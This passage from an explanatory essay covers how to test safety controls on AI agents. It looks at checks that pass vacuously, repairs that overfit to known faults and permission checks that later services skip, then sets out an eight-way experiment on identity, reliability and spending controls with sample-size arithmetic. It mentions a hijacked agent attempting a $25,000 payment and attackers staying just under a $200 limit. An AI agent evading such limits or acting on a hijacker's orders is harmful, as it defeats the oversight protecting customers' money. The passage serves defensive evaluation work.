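A test can also target the right part of the system and still be worthless. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe checks that pass when what they should examine is missing. At the retailer, a check that every refund in the log has approval would pass if the log were empty. They also found checks that took the answer from the component being tested, which is like asking the refund agent whether its refund was correct. Their measuring tool found 47 faulty checks in their own published catalogue of agent workflows, and all 47 had passed review.

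The researchers repaired the checks and tried them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, none of which the checks wrongly accepted. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks further, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3%. The repairs had fitted the checks to the first set of faults, so the perfect score mostly showed that this set could no longer reveal weaknesses. The retailer should likewise keep some test cases hidden from the people who build the controls, and replace those cases once the builders have seen the results.

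Deleting existing rules can't reveal where a rule is missing. When Microsoft tested a banking agent, it found a sound, well-tested permission check for deposit accounts, but the services added later for loans, brokerage and client records never called it. Microsoft found this gap by generating test cases from the requirement that every service must check permission, instead of from the existing code. The retailer could do the same by listing every way to give a customer money or credit, then trying each one without permission.

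### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows what identity, reliability and spending controls each contribute when a company uses all three. An experiment could find out by switching each one on and off separately:

| Control | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | All copies share one login | Each copy has its own credential and delegated limits |
| Reliability | Autonomy stays the same whatever the errors | The error record and circuit breakers restrict the agent |
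| Spending | Alerts arrive after the money has gone | The software reserves money before each action |

Turning each of the three controls on or off gives eight combinations, from no controls to all three. Testing every combination is better than removing one control at a time from the full system. Suppose a hijacked agent tries to pay $25,000. Its $200 permission limit and the $20,000 daily ceiling would each block the payment. Removing just one of them would change nothing, so both would look useless, even though the payment would go through if both were off.

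The agents should face the same scenarios under all eight combinations of controls, with the same model and a simulated bank. Each scenario should come with a record of past errors, because reliability controls respond to weeks of errors and a single scenario is too short to produce them. Someone other than the builders should write the scenarios, and anyone who judges the results shouldn't know which controls were on. Afterward, a separate team that knows all the rules should attack each combination, since a thief who knows about the $200 limit will stay under it by asking for, say, $190.

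The number of runs depends on how small a difference the experiment needs to detect. Suppose a control reduces harmful actions from 4% of runs to 2%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed on each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.04 and *p*₂ is 0.02. This gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs with the control on and 1,140 with it off.

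The eight-way design is efficient because every run helps test the identity, reliability and spending controls. Each control is on in four combinations and off in the other four. With 285 runs of each combination, or 2,280 in total, there are 1,140 runs with each control on and 1,140 with it off.

Testing whether the controls affect one another takes many more runs than measuring each control's average effect. Suppose identity controls reduce harmful actions from 5% to 2% when spending controls are off, but only from 3% to 2% when spending controls are on. The average reduction is two percentage points. To detect that the reduction depends on spending controls, testers have to distinguish a three-point reduction from a one-point reduction, and both estimates are uncertain.

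| Question | Difference to detect | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does one control reduce harmful actions? | 4% against 2% | About 2,280 |
| Does its effect depend on a second control? | A fall of 3 points against a fall of 1 | About 9,100 |
| Does that dependence change with the third control? | A further difference of 2 points | About 36,400 |
| Does one control increase false denials? | 2% against 3% of legitimate tasks | About 7,600 |

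The last row matters because a study large enough to show that a control halves harmful actions could still easily miss a 50% increase in false denials. The published result would then make the control appear to reduce harm without blocking more legitimate actions.

Having people judge every result would cost more than running the model. At $0.20 a run, even 36,400 runs would cost about $7,300, but judging the results at three minutes each would take 1,820 hours. Software can check most results against the simulated bank's records, leaving people to judge the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

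Starting with 2,280 runs would be sensible, provided the researchers didn't use them to rank the eight combinations. Each combination would get 285 runs, so one with a 4% rate of harmful actions would produce about 11 of them and one with a 2% rate about six, a difference small enough that chance could reverse the order.
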